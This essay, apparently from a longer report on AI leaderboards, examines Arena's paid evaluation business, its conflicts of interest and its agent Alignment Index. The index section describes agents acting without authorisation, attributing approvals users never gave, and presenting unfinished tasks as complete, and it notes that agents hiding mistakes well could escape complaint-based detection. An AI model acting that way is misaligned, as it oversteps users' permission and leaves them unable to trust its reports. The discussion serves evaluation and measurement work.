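Arena began as a university project and is now a company. In September 2025 it introduced AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives developers and other businesses detailed analyses of feedback from Arena's users. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) reached $100 million in June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so this income could fall quickly if they tested fewer models.

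Investors valued LMArena at $1.7 billion in January 2026, nearly three times its valuation of May 2025 (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*). In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (HedgeCo.Net, *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the round.

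TechCrunch's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, the description of an interview with two of the founders, asks whether money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic creates a conflict of interest. It does in the ordinary sense of the term, because a company that ranks its own customers has a reason to keep them happy, but that doesn't mean it has favoured any of them.

The most obvious risk of Arena's paid service is that it will discourage stricter rules, rather than that someone will alter a score. Limiting private variants could reduce Arena's sales if developers pay for those tests, and so could publishing the disappointing results. Arena has adopted neither rule. The revenue can't explain the origin of the private testing policy, which was already in place in March 2024, long before Arena had a service to sell, but it may make the policy harder to change.

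Arena defends itself as a neutral outsider. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the October investment, quotes the company's argument that fixed tests fail once models recognise them, so the world needs a neutral third party to examine how AI behaves in real use. In the TechCrunch interview, the founders discussed what they call "structural neutrality".

The board's design supports this defence better than the slogan does. Visitors' votes decide the contests, and the ranking code is public. Arena also releases some of its data, so outsiders can check that those votes produce roughly the published order. They can't check the votes that Arena doesn't release, or confirm that it treats every developer the same before release. A direct test for favouritism would compare developers' ranks on Arena and on other boards before and after they became Arena's customers.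 This would require a list of customers and the dates they became customers.

### The Alignment Index

On 8 October 2026, the day it announced the new investment, Arena launched an Alignment Index for agents. The index uses sessions in which people gave agents real work, and it counts three kinds of failure:

- The agent does something the user did not authorise.
- It attributes a choice or approval to the user that the user never gave.
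- It presents a task as finished when it isn't, which Arena calls deceptive completion.

OpenAI's models took several of the top places in the first results, while Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

Arena revised the method less than six weeks later. The original version was meant to measure deception but relied on users' objections to find failures, so an agent that hid its mistakes well would have drawn fewer complaints and received a better score. Language models now read each sampled session in full, including the agent's use of tools, and Arena counts a failure only if most of them agree.

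The new criteria are strict. If a user asks whether a newsletter is scheduled yet, and the agent schedules it, that counts as an unauthorised action. If a user asks for slides that cover all of their notes, and the agent leaves out one of eight points without mentioning it, that counts as deceptive completion. If the agent offers two options and the user says "continue", that doesn't count as choosing either. Most models' failure rates went up under these criteria. Arena describes the rankings as broadly consistent with the earlier ones, but gives no correlation.

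Majority voting helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges misjudges 10 per cent of sessions. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong in 2.8 per cent of sessions, but if they all misjudge the same sessions, it will still be wrong in 10 per cent. Arena chose judges from several laboratories, which should help. But Kim and colleagues found that language models tend to share their mistakes, so the judges' errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

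Even a small error rate matters when failures are rare. If 2 in 100 sessions are real failures and the judges' majority vote is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time, more than half of the flagged sessions would be false alarms. Arena's announcement of the revision doesn't report any comparison of the judges with human reviewers on a sample of sessions, which would show how accurate the judges are.

The index measures something fairly narrow despite its broad name. It covers misconduct by agents in ordinary use, which is worth measuring because fixed tests seldom capture it. It doesn't show how a model would behave in situations that Arena's users rarely create. Arena also keeps the index separate from its main agent ranking, so an agent with a poor record of acting without permission can still come first in the main ranking.

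### Developers and universities as operators

Boards run or funded by model developers have a more direct conflict of interest than Arena, since they rank the developers' own products. Two Arabic boards don't show a clear difference between developer and university boards, although universities should have less reason to favour a company. TII, which makes the Falcon models, put a competitor's model first on QIMMA. Stanford's researchers built HELM Arabic with Arabic.AI, and that company's model came first. Two boards are too few to show whether ownership affects results, and Arabic.AI's model may have deserved its place.

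The distinction is less clear for Arena. It started at the University of California, Berkeley, and Roof and Drew report that the University of California co-led its January investment round. A university with shares in a leaderboard company benefits if the company sells more evaluations.

Boards that don't sell anything still have to find money for computing. TII supplied the hardware for the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, and Hugging Face used its own for the English board. If a board funded in either way publishes its questions, code and answers, readers can check a sponsor's result for themselves. They can't do this when the test is hidden, so the operator's independence matters most for hidden tests.
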